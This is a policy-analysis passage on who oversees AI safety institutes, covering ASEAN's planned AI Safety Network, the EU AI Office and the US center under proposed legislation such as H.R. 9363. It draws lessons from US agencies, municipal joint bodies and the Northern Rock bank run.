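
### ASEAN's network

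ASEAN's leaders founded the AI Safety Network in a declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025, which ASEAN (2025) published under the short name "ASEAN AI SAFE". Malaysia had promoted the idea. After the region's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, Malaysia's digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, an announcement by MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government body that hosted the research centre involved.

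Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* notes that the network is voluntary. It is meant to spread good practice, help governments build expertise, support research and work with industry and foreign partners, but it cannot fine a company or demand a model. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders asked ministers to define how the network would operate and find a lasting source of money, and that Malaysia was to bring a formal proposal to the next meeting of digital ministers.

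That meeting took place in Hanoi in January 2026. The ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministers also settled the operating rules and the funding.

The network is intended to report through several levels. Once it is running, it will support a regular meeting of senior digital officials, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. These officials answer to the digital ministers, who answer to the heads of government. But the officials already have a working group on AI governance, which the ministers called the focal point for ASEAN's dealings with outside partners on AI in their Hanoi statement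 (ASEAN, 2026). The network has a similar task, so a foreign institute that wanted to arrange a joint test would not know which of the two to approach.

ASEAN's charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus. If the members cannot agree, they can refer the matter to the heads of government, who may choose another way to decide but usually seek consensus too. In practice, one determined government can hold up a decision. This protects small states and makes it easier for countries with very different political systems to join. It also encourages members to avoid subjects that would embarrass one of them, such as a weakness in a model that a member's state-owned company has just bought.

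In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) anticipated a launch the following year. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a director, a budget or a joint evaluation. The network may have made progress in private, and thirteen months is not long for a new organisation with eleven members. For now, however, it is better described as a plan with a location than as a working institute.

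| Power | EU AI Office | ASEAN AI Safety Network |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints and dismisses the head | Commission | Not publicly settled |
| Sets the budget | Commission, within a budget that Parliament and the Council adopt | Left to the digital ministers |
| Gives instructions | Commission, through Virkkunen and DG CNECT | Digital ministers and senior officials, by consensus |
| Approves publication | Commission, with a duty to publish certain decisions about AI systems | Not publicly settled |
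| Answers to the legislature | Virkkunen and the Commission, to the European Parliament | Each minister separately, to a national parliament where there is one |

The difference would matter most in an emergency. If evaluators found that a new model could help attackers shut down hospitals, the Commission could order its developer to keep it off the European market, and the developer could challenge the order in court. ASEAN's network could at most circulate a warning, and only if its members had agreed on a procedure. Each government would then have to act under its own laws. Singapore, which has its own institute, might respond within days, while a country without evaluators might have nobody able to judge the warning.

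If the warning came too late, a member of the Philippine Congress could question only the Philippine government, which could truthfully reply that ten other governments had to agree. ASEAN has an assembly of national legislators, but it cannot summon the network's ministers or dismiss anyone. This gap in accountability matters little as long as the network mostly runs training courses and shares advice. It would become serious if governments relied on the network for warnings instead of building their own expertise.

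Malaysia could also gain more influence than the other members. It proposed the network, led the study and will host the secretariat. If it also pays most of the staff, they will in practice answer both to a council of eleven governments that meets occasionally and to a ministry in the same city that pays their salaries. A funding agreement that states who employs the staff and who can dismiss them would be easier to negotiate now, before anyone is hired.

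## Evidence from other public bodies on one superior or several

Nobody appears to have done a controlled comparison of AI safety institutes that answer to one superior and those that answer to several, and there are probably too few institutes to do so. Better evidence comes from American federal agencies, services that European municipalities run together, and British bank supervision.

Researchers in these fields measure different outcomes: how much control superiors have over a body, how well the body does its work, and whether the public can work out whom to blame. A result about one is easily mistaken for a result about another. For example, a minister who can stop an institute's reports with a phone call has a great deal of control, but the reports may still be poor, and the public may never learn about the call.

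### Many committees and one president

The official inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks urged Congress to give oversight of homeland security to a single committee in each chamber. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. Clinton and colleagues asked whether spreading oversight in this way increases or reduces Congress's influence over agencies.

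In 2007 and 2008, the researchers tried to survey every federal executive who ran programmes. Of 6,690 people, 2,225 from 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least some questions. The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had on their agency's policy decisions. They also estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, choosing from ranges such as 1–2 or 3–4. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other to get a score between −4 (total domination by Congress) and +4 (total domination by the White House).

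Across 95 agencies, each step up in the number of committees, for example from 1–2 to 3–4, was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The result controls for the agency's ideology, the number of policy areas it covers and its importance to President George W. Bush's agenda, and it held when the researchers excluded political appointees. Among executives within the same agency, the shift was only about 0.07 points per step.

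Two findings count against the possibility that Congress added committees where the president was already strong: committee jurisdictions change slowly, and agencies whose executives reported growing White House involvement did not have more committees. It was harder to establish why the relationship exists. Clinton and colleagues could identify the committees and their political positions for 30 agencies. In 25 of these, at least one committee stood to the left of the agency and another to the right, so disagreement and the effort of coordination were almost always present together. The spread of the committees' views had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the number of committees. This counts slightly against disagreement as the explanation and in favour of free-riding or the effort of coordination, though the researchers call the underlying data weak.

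The survey recorded perceptions during a single Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. It also measured relative influence, so the score could rise because the White House gained influence or because Congress lost it. The researchers did not ask whether the agencies with many overseers did worse work.

The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that a body with many superiors escapes control, because the agencies seem to have moved closer to the president, the one superior who could take a single position. *The Diversity of Delegation and Consequences for Bureaucratic Responsiveness* (2013), a working paper that also relies on federal executives' perceptions, reports that agencies with several missions similarly put the president's demands ahead of those of Congress. Clinton and colleagues cite Whitford's 2005 article on competing political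 superiors, *The Pursuit of Political Control by Multiple Principals*, among other works, for the argument that disagreement within Congress helps a president.

France's institute, INESIA, is a close parallel because different parliamentary committees question its two steering offices. If the American pattern holds there, this split would give ministers more power relative to parliament but would not make INESIA any freer.

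### An agency that did not obey

Agencies also have views of their own. Wood's *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements* tracks the US Environmental Protection Agency's clean-air monitoring and its actions against polluters month by month from 1977 to 1985. Soon after taking office in 1981, President Ronald Reagan replaced the agency's leaders with opponents of regulation. Large budget cuts approved by Congress began later that year. In March 1983 the agency's head left amid criticism from Congress.

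Since the dates of these changes are known, Wood could test whether enforcement rose or fell after each one. Wood concluded that elected politicians have only limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and a zeal for using them. Such an agency can even do the opposite of what its superiors want.

The study covers one agency in an unusually bitter period, and other events in the same months could have affected enforcement. The number of superiors did not change either, only how far they agreed, since the president and Congress both backed the budget cuts but were at odds by 1983. Still, the study is a useful warning that a reporting line does not guarantee obedience, because a hostile president had the power of appointment from the first day and did not get the enforcement record he wanted.

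### Companies with several municipal owners

Municipalities often set up a joint company or association to collect refuse, fight fires or treat wastewater. Each municipality is then one of that body's superiors. The body's costs are easier to measure than the quality of federal policy.

*Multiple principals, multiple problems* (Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel, 2019) reviews earlier research on such arrangements and contains no new data. It reports that owners may leave monitoring to each other or duplicate it, and may lobby the company separately, while its managers gain freedom. *Performance of municipally owned corporations* (Voorn, van Genugten and Van Thiel, 2020) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to all of the about 800 Dutch companies owned by municipalities. Of the many factors that the researchers expected to affect performance, only size, access to resources and the interaction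 between owners made a detectable difference.

So how the owners dealt with one another mattered, but so did money and scale. The main weaknesses are that directors rated their own companies and that fewer than a third of those sent the questionnaire returned it. A director tired of quarrelling owners may give the company a low mark for that reason.

Norwegian refuse collection provides a sharper test, because two theories predict opposite results. Under the first, scattered ownership lets managers run a service inefficiently because no owner watches them closely. Under the second, the main problem is that politicians distort services to win votes, so a company with several owners should do better because no single politician can control it. Sørensen (2008), in *Does Public Ownership Impair Efficiency in Norwegian Refuse Collection?*, compared the two, and the evidence favoured the first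 theory. This gives some support to the case for a single superior, in a service whose results are visible every week.

Results from elsewhere are less consistent. *Styles of Inter-municipal Cooperation and the Multiple Principal Problem*, by Bel, Bischoff and colleagues, collects studies from seven European countries. Voorn is a co-author, so the review is not fully independent of the Dutch work.

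| Place and service | Arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, fire services | Joint provision | Can improve performance, but more partners raise costs and lower quality |
| Hesse in Germany, wastewater | Joint association | Less efficient than municipalities working alone |
| Hesse in Germany, wastewater | Small municipality delegates to a larger one | More efficient |
| Netherlands, various services | Joint provision | Higher spending in one study, savings in another |
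| Italy, unions of municipalities | Joint council and executive | Spending per person about 5% lower in one study, no strong effect on efficiency in another |
| Aragon and Catalonia in Spain | Separate county council | Lower costs |

The results from Hesse come closest to comparing shared control with control by a single body. They favour the single body, although a small town that hands its wastewater to a large neighbour also gains from the neighbour's bigger plant. In Italy the savings came from unions with more members, whereas the Norwegian results favour fewer partners.

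In Spain, municipalities decide whether to hand a service over to the county. Parties choose the county council's members from among local councillors, in line with the local election results, and the members do not represent their own municipalities. The county government answers only to that council. Bel and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem of multiple principals, because the body delivering the service has one superior instead of thirty. They also admit that half of Spain's municipalities have roughly 500 inhabitants or fewer, so almost any form of pooling would save money there. They could not test the two explanations against each other because they lacked comparable data across countries.

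The EU's AI Office has an arrangement like the Spanish one, since it answers to the Commission, not the member states. ASEAN's planned network looks more like the joint boards on which every municipality has a seat.

### Watching more and seeing less

Elected councils can struggle to supervise bodies that several municipalities run jointly. VU Amsterdam's *Municipal cooperation* (2026) summarises Rob de Greef's doctoral research on these bodies in the Netherlands. Formally, each council supervises the alderman or mayor it sends to the joint board, and de Greef found that this meets the legal minimum for democracy. In practice, councillors lose track as the number of joint bodies grows. Officials also often prepare decisions at the regional level, so councils hear about them too late to change much.

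De Greef's evidence is mainly legal (treaties, the constitution, statutes and parliamentary history), so it does not measure how often councils miss something. But it describes a loss that a study of costs would overlook, because a joint body could become cheaper while fewer people outside it could say who was responsible. De Greef proposes supervising bodies according to what they do, lightly if they carry out practical tasks and more strictly if they shape policy and control large budgets.

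In *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a 2011 book chapter that draws on Dutch public agencies, Thomas Schillemans and Mark Bovens asked whether having to account to several forums overloads an agency or makes oversight more reliable. They accepted that it takes time and can expose managers to contradictory standards. They also saw a benefit in redundancy, because a client council or an outside expert may notice something a ministry has no reason to look for. Their discussion concerns forums to which an agency explains its decisions, not superiors who give it orders. An agency can explain the same decision to four audiences without contradicting itself, but it cannot carry out two incompatible instructions. The chapter's weakness is that it does not compare the number of errors with and without the additional forums.

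Experiments can at least isolate the effect of conflicting audiences. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Philip Tetlock made people answerable to two audiences with opposing views. Some delayed the decision or passed it to somebody else, and others worked harder to find a complex compromise. Both reactions are plausible at an AI safety institute. If the digital ministry wants a full report on a model and the security ministry wants none, the institute's head might delay the report, or might work on a version that removes the dangerous details and keeps the conclusion. But people in a laboratory have no careers at stake and seldom face the same audience again, so the experiment cannot show which reaction would be more common at an institute.

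### Three authorities for British banks

The history of British bank supervision shows all three outcomes at once. Until the late 1990s the Bank of England, the central bank, supervised commercial banks. In May 1997 the new Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown, announced that a new regulator, which became the Financial Services Authority (FSA), would take over this work. A memorandum of understanding published that October divided the tasks between the FSA, the Bank and the Treasury, and the three bodies revised it in 2006.

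| Authority | Task under the memorandum | Part in the crisis of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | Authorise and supervise individual banks | Warned the other two about Northern Rock in mid-August |
| Bank of England | Watch over the stability of the financial system as a whole and carry out any emergency lending | Declined to lend to banks in general on easier terms, then made an emergency loan to Northern Rock |
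| Treasury | Look after the law and the overall structure, with the Chancellor approving emergency support | Approved the loan, then guaranteed the deposits |

The memorandum called for clear accountability and no duplication, and a standing committee chaired by the Treasury brought the three bodies together regularly. The arrangement put none of them in charge of the other two in a crisis. The Chancellor had the final say on emergency support, but the Treasury had no operational responsibility for what the FSA and the Bank did.

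Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, had grown very fast by borrowing from financial markets, and ordinary savers supplied less than a quarter of its funding. When those markets seized up on 9 August 2007, it could no longer refinance its debts as they fell due. The FSA alerted the Bank and the Treasury within days, which left about a month to prepare.

The three authorities spent much of that month looking for a private buyer. Lloyds TSB was interested but wanted a large loan from the Bank of England, and the talks failed. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, worried that generous lending would reward banks for taking reckless risks. On the evening of 13 September, before the authorities had announced anything, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Savers began to queue outside its branches the next morning.

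Queuing was rational because the deposit insurance scheme covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. A saver with £20,000 stood to lose £1,800 and might have waited months for the rest. The queues lasted until Alistair Darling, by then Chancellor, announced on 17 September that the government would guarantee the deposits. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

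### Who was in charge?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published *The run on the Rock*, its report on the failure of Northern Rock, in January 2008. When members asked Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, who had been in charge, he asked what they meant by "in charge". His reply was fair, since the authorities' memorandum of understanding put each of them in charge of something, but it also illustrated the committee's complaint that the system had failed and, in the eyes of the public, had lacked clear leadership. The committee proposed a new head of financial stability at the Bank, with responsibility for failing banks. The Financial Services Authority would have continued to supervise banks, so two bodies would still have overseen any bank in trouble.

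The committee found it much easier to assign responsibility for the months before August. It held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties, and found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as regulator. The warning signs included the bank's rapid growth and a share price that had been falling since February. At the end of June the FSA had even approved a new way for the bank to calculate its capital needs, which allowed the directors to raise the dividend by about 30%.

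Parliament could thus blame one authority for poor supervision, but it was harder to assign blame for the handling of the run because all three authorities were responsible for it. They also shared responsibility for the deposit scheme. Before 2007 they had discussed the scheme's weaknesses and the lack of a special procedure for failing banks. Fixing these problems would have benefited all three, but no authority had to answer alone for the delay.

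Knowing whom to blame did not lead to severe consequences. A senior FSA executive, Clive Briault, left in 2008 by mutual consent. The government reappointed King for another five years within days of the committee's report.

### The case against blaming the division

A defender of the three-way system can argue that Northern Rock failed because one authority did its job badly, and that a single authority with the same team would have missed the same danger. The FSA had sole responsibility for supervising the bank and all the powers it needed. Its internal audit, published in March 2008, described high staff turnover, with three department heads responsible for the bank in less than three years. The supervisors had not given Northern Rock a risk-reduction programme, and had allowed three years, the longest interval permitted, before its next full assessment.

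Earlier British history supports this reply. The Bank of England was still the supervisor when it had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984 and when Barings collapsed in 1995. Canada's record supports it too, since Canada had also separated its bank supervisor, central bank and finance ministry, and none of its large banks failed in 2008.

The reply seems right about why Northern Rock got into trouble but is less convincing about the run. Supervision had already failed by mid-August, but the authorities still had a month to prepare a guarantee and an announcement. One person with the power to decide would probably have asked how savers would react to the news. Even so, a single authority might not have done better, because it too would have had no quick legal way to take over a failing bank.

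The later reforms changed both the authorities' legal powers and which authority leads in a crisis, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The Banking Act 2009 gave the authorities power to sell or take over a failing bank. From April 2013, the Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the FSA and returned supervision of banks' financial soundness to the Bank of England. A separate Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat their customers. The Bank now leads in a crisis. It must warn the Treasury when public money is at risk, and the Treasury can then give it certain orders. Britain still has several authorities, but it is much clearer which one has to act.

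In March 2023 the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank ran into trouble on a Friday, and by Monday morning the Bank of England had sold it to HSBC for £1. This went far better than the handling of Northern Rock. But the British arm was a much smaller bank with an eager buyer, and the sale relied on the powers of the 2009 Act, so clear leadership can explain only part of the difference.

Concentrating power raised concerns about who would check the person in charge. In 2011, before the reform took effect, the Treasury Committee, whose members had once asked who was in charge, complained in *Accountability of the Bank of England* that the Bank's governing board was too weak for the powers the Bank was about to receive.

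### Which findings carry over to AI safety institutes

In the Northern Rock case, three bodies shared a task, but the FSA never had to obey both the Bank and the Treasury, so it is not a pure example of one body with several superiors. The case is most relevant where institutes share work with other agencies, as the US center does with the NSA, or where several authorities must agree before anyone issues a warning.

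The part about the lost month applies well to AI safety institutes. The American executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days for examining a model, about as long as the British authorities had. Suppose that on day 10 evaluators find that a model can break into hospital networks. If the center, the NSA and the White House spend the next 20 days discussing a fix with the company and nobody prepares a warning for hospitals, a leak on day 25 could cause the same kind of panic. This could happen even if the institute had no regulatory powers, because it only requires a finding that other people would urgently want to know about.

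The Northern Rock case is a weaker guide to how far an institute should be blamed for the failure itself. The FSA could have ordered the bank to hold more cash, whereas an institute without such powers can only test and warn. A committee could fairly ask that institute whether it chose the right test, understood the result and told the right people, but not why the model reached the market.

The results on municipal costs need the most caution, because a town can measure its waste collection but few ministers can tell a thorough AI evaluation from a superficial one. In theory, several superiors do the most harm where they understand the work least, so the Norwegian figures may understate the problem for AI institutes. But a good evaluation team is expensive whatever the size of the country, and a state with no evaluators is in a similar position to a Spanish village with 500 inhabitants.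 For some ASEAN members, even an inefficient joint institute could be better than anything they could afford alone.

The American findings on control probably apply in direction but not in size. Most of the agencies that Clinton and colleagues surveyed had statutes and large budgets that Congress could use to influence them. A legislature has fewer means of influence over an institute created by a minister's announcement, and splitting scrutiny between committees would weaken that influence further. Wood's result applies least, because the Environmental Protection Agency could use its large staff and legal powers to resist. The US center had neither, and it reportedly stopped publishing model assessments when officials told it to. Its evaluators could protest mainly by leaving, which would have hurt the quality of the work more than it hurt the White House.

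The finding that transfers most easily to AI safety institutes is that capacity matters as well as the reporting line. Size and resources mattered for the Dutch companies, and staff turnover contributed to the failures at the FSA. An institute with an acting head and a few overworked testers would miss things under any reporting line. Comparisons between the British institute and the US center that ignore capacity will give the reporting line too much credit or blame.

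Governments could produce better evidence at little cost. The British institute changed departments in July 2026 but kept most of its staff and work, so researchers could compare the months before and after the move. To measure control, they could record how often a minister or adviser changed the testing plan. To measure quality, they could count the serious weaknesses the institute found before a model's release and those others found later. To measure blame, they could check how many of Parliament's questions were answered by someone who had made the decision. This would measure the three outcomes separately, though the institute's new money and the surge of political interest in AI would make it harder to attribute any changes to the move.

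## Laws and agreements that fix who answers for an institute

A government can pass a law that sets out who answers for an institute. The US center still had no such law in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Ministries can also sign an agreement, which is quicker to make but easier to ignore.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

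The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, has got further than any other bill about the center. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18 with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. He mainly wanted continuity. In January he told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the center should have a basis in law, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Neither is reported to have discussed protecting the center from the White House, which may explain some of what the bill leaves out.

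A week after the bill was introduced, the House science committee replaced its text and approved it 29 to 0. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, set up the center within NIST and appoint its director. The director would have to consult the science adviser, the secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies, but would not have to follow their advice. The national cyber director, whose office reportedly helped stop the center's publications that same month, is not on the list, although the center's director could also consult other agencies.

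The Executive Office of the President would also have to include the director in any process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science adviser's office. The director could publish evaluations at their own discretion. Once a year, the Secretary would report to one committee in each chamber of Congress on the center's budget, goals and consultations.

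Most of the text would write down the chain of command that existed before 2026. The main change is that it names the director as the person who decides on publication.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what the center received in fiscal 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The amendments that passed did not change whom the director answers to. According to the House Science Committee, they added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI that carries out AI research.

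The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-September, when Obernolte told a conference that several AI bills might be combined for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). On that day the Democrats take over the House, and any bill that has not become law lapses. Committee approval is a weak sign that a bill will become law. The same committee approved a similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), two days after its introduction, but it never became law.

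### Would the bill have made a difference in 2026?

| Event | Most relevant clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| White House reportedly forces out the director after four days | The Secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or limit on removal | Still possible, and nobody has to explain it |
| Officials stop the publication of model assessments | The director may publish evaluations at discretion | Still possible, but Congress knows who had the legal right to decide |
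| White House plans to take over three senior officials, and staff report to it informally | The center is part of NIST | Blocks a transfer of the whole center, but not the loan of staff or informal reporting |

The text would not have kept Collin Burns in his post. In American law, whoever appoints an official can normally remove them unless Congress provides otherwise, so the president could have told the Secretary to replace him. The text also would not have filled the vacancy Chris Fall left in July, because the Secretary's three-month deadline to appoint a director runs from the date the law takes effect, not from a director's departure.

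Congress could at least have required an explanation. Since 2008, presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who audits a federal department from within. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. A similar rule for the center might not have kept Burns in the job either, but the government would have had to give a written reason or clearly break the law.

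Had the publication clause applied to the June halt, White House officials would have had to persuade Fall or get the Secretary to give the order. Ro Khanna, the representative who wrote to Commerce about the halt, would have known that the decision legally belonged to Fall. But the clause permits publication without requiring it, so Fall might well have complied and announced that publication was not "appropriate". Congress would then have had someone to question, though the halt would have looked like the director's own judgment.

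The yearly report would have helped little. It is due within 90 days of the president's budget, which normally comes out in February, so Congress might not have read about a halt in June until the following May. Even then, the Secretary would not have had to list finished assessments that the center was holding back. The publication clause also does not mention the tests that companies agree to voluntarily, and another clause keeps whatever a company supplies secret unless the company consents. A better rule would give both committees a quarterly list of finished but unpublished assessments, with the reason for each delay and the name of the official who asked for it.

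The bill would have done little to stop the reported move of three officials to the White House, described in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Because the text places the center in NIST, moving the whole center would have required Congress's approval. But agencies routinely lend staff to the White House, and the text prohibits neither that nor informal instructions. The director's right to send assessments to the science adviser's office might even have made the arrangement easier to defend, since Kratsios runs that office. No law makes the center independent, and this bill would not either, although PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

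The director would probably have gained a place in Trump's Super Intelligence Force. CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* that the president announced the group in a social media post, which leaves some doubt about whether the Executive Office "convened" it. Even with a place, the director would have been a guest with no evident say in the group's decisions.

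A statute would have protected the center's name better than it would have protected its director. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump's September order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" applied to correspondence and "non-statutory documents", so officials would have found it harder to rename a center that Congress had named. The committee's text, however, gives the center two different names.

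### The broader draft and the idea of moving the center

Two weeks before he introduced H.R. 9363, Obernolte released a much longer draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary set up the center directly and does not place it in NIST. This would remove a level between the center's director and the Secretary. The director, not the Secretary, would write the yearly report, so the committees would hear from the person who ran the tests.

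The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years. The center could also charge fees to the largest AI developers and to the private auditors it licensed, and could spend those fees without a further vote in Congress. That would make it harder for a Secretary or a hostile committee to cut off the center's funding, but part of its income would come from companies whose models it tests. The draft limits this risk by tying the fees to the center's costs and requiring a public procedure to set them.

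Licensing auditors would also make the center accountable for more. Suppose a licensed auditor approved a company's safety plan, and the company's model then helped someone attack a water system. A committee could ask the director why that auditor had a license and whether anyone had read the audit. Under H.R. 9363, the committee could ask only about the center's own work.

The draft would have done no better than H.R. 9363 in the events of 2026. It does not protect the director from removal. It would require the center to publish summaries of audit findings, but it has no general rule on publishing the center's own evaluations. The draft also expires after three years, and H.R. 9363 after five. These expiry dates force Congress to reconsider the center, but they also mean a future majority could close it by doing nothing.

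Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, because as many as eight committees could otherwise have claimed jurisdiction over it. The safety rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee while H.R. 9363 stayed with the science committee. By December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

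Some lawmakers would move the center further. H.R. 9363 allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST for another part of the department or become a separate agency within Commerce. Transformer reported that members of Congress had also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Energy has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War and State have more expertise in military use and diplomacy, respectively.

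The Department of Energy seems the strongest candidate, since few other departments could give evaluators secure laboratories and large computers. But its history shows the risk of giving one agency conflicting missions. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress gave the regulation to a separate agency. The commission's other work eventually passed to the Department of Energy. The War Department would be a worse host, because it buys AI and had just been in a bitter dispute with one of the developers the center tests. In any department, the White House could still remove the center's director or stop its reports unless Congress also restricted those powers.

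### A lead superior who must consult

Governments use four broad types of shared control. In the simplest, one superior makes the decision but must consult the others first.

Under American wildlife law, a federal agency that wants to build a dam in the habitat of an endangered fish must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which normally has 135 days to consult and write an opinion. The agency then makes the decision, but the Supreme Court found in Bennett v. Spear (1997) that these opinions have a "powerful coercive effect", because an agency that ignores one risks penalties if it harms the species.

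Consultation takes time. It may also become a veto, as wildlife opinions nearly have, or a formality if the lead can ignore advice without risk. A modest safeguard is to require the lead to reply in writing to any advice it rejects. The adviser still has no veto, but a committee can later compare the advice with the reply.

Congress might also put two departments in charge of emergencies by accident. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after an incident, provided the department had first consulted Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects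 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Either bill alone would make clear who has to act in an emergency, but if Congress passed both without reconciling them, each department could wait for the other to act.

### A board that votes

A joint board turns several superiors into a collective principal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, is a good example because it has a timetable. The Treasury chairs it, and its voting members include Commerce, Defense, Justice, State and Energy. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote. The committee normally has up to 45 days to review a case and another 45 to investigate it, and the president has 15 days to decide if the case is referred to the White House.

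In December 2024 the committee could not agree on Nippon Steel's offer for U.S. Steel and passed the decision to President Joe Biden, who blocked the purchase in January 2025. The timetable meant that the disagreement ended by a known date, and everyone knew who had made the final choice. But passing the decision to the president also turned a technical question about security into a political one, less than three weeks before Biden left office. Trump approved a revised deal in June 2025.

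A board with nobody above it can get stuck for much longer. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and needs four votes to act, so it can't act on a complaint if its members split three to three. The courts have partly addressed this by requiring members who block a case against the advice of the commission's lawyers to explain why in writing. The commission also had too few members to take any vote for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020.

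An institute with two ministries on its board would need a way to break ties from the start. Giving the institute's head a third vote would do this, but it would also give both ministries a strong reason to fight over the appointment.

### Separate tasks under a written agreement

Dividing the work lets each superior direct what it knows best. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture signed an agreement about meat grown from animal cells. The FDA supervises the cells while they grow, and the department takes over when the producer harvests them. Such agreements take little effort to make, and the two sides can revise them without a new law.

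Agreements that divide tasks between agencies tend to fail at the boundary between the tasks, as the British agreement on bank supervision did in 2007. In an American case from 2010, two egg producers in Iowa recalled more than half a billion eggs during a salmonella outbreak. The FDA was responsible for the safety of whole eggs, but the Department of Agriculture had staff at one of the producers grading eggs for quality. They had recorded insects and overflowing rubbish but had not told the FDA. An agreement between an AI safety institute's superiors therefore needs to require each side to pass on worrying information, even when it concerns the other side's task.

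Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill on advanced AI models in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, and the NSA would review each model before release. The review could last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

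This settles what happens when an official is late, which many agreements leave open, but it does so by letting the release go ahead. Suppose that on day 55 the NSA sees signs that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and needs three weeks to be sure. The company could release the model after day 60. Commerce might then blame the NSA for working slowly, and the NSA might blame Commerce for rules that allowed too little time. A safer default would let the NSA pause the countdown once, for a fixed period, if its director signed a statement that the agency had found a specific danger.

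### A statutory body that answers to the legislature

Like an AI safety institute, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces technical assessments that can embarrass ministers, but it has no power to give orders. It forecasts the economy and the public finances, and a 2011 law gives it "complete discretion" over how it does its work. The Chancellor of the Exchequer needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

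The weakness of this design became clear in September 2022, when Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without commissioning a forecast. The office had a draft ready and had offered to update it, but the law left the timing of forecasts to the Chancellor. Parliament changed the law in 2024, and the office can now publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces very large measures without one. The equivalent for an AI safety institute would be a right to test a model without a minister's request and to publish the result.

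The office is also a rare case in which a mistake had consequences for the person in charge. In November 2025 it accidentally made its budget forecast available online before the Chancellor's speech, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. No minister directed the office's daily work, so he could not easily have blamed one for the error.

Independence reduces an institute's access to information. Economic forecasters can work largely from data that ministries must supply, whereas AI evaluators need secret intelligence and the goodwill of companies. A security agency may share less with a body that reports to parliament. American law also limits what such a body can do, because the Supreme Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A body that answered only to Congress could therefore test models and publish the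 results, but it could not license auditors as the Great American AI Act would require.

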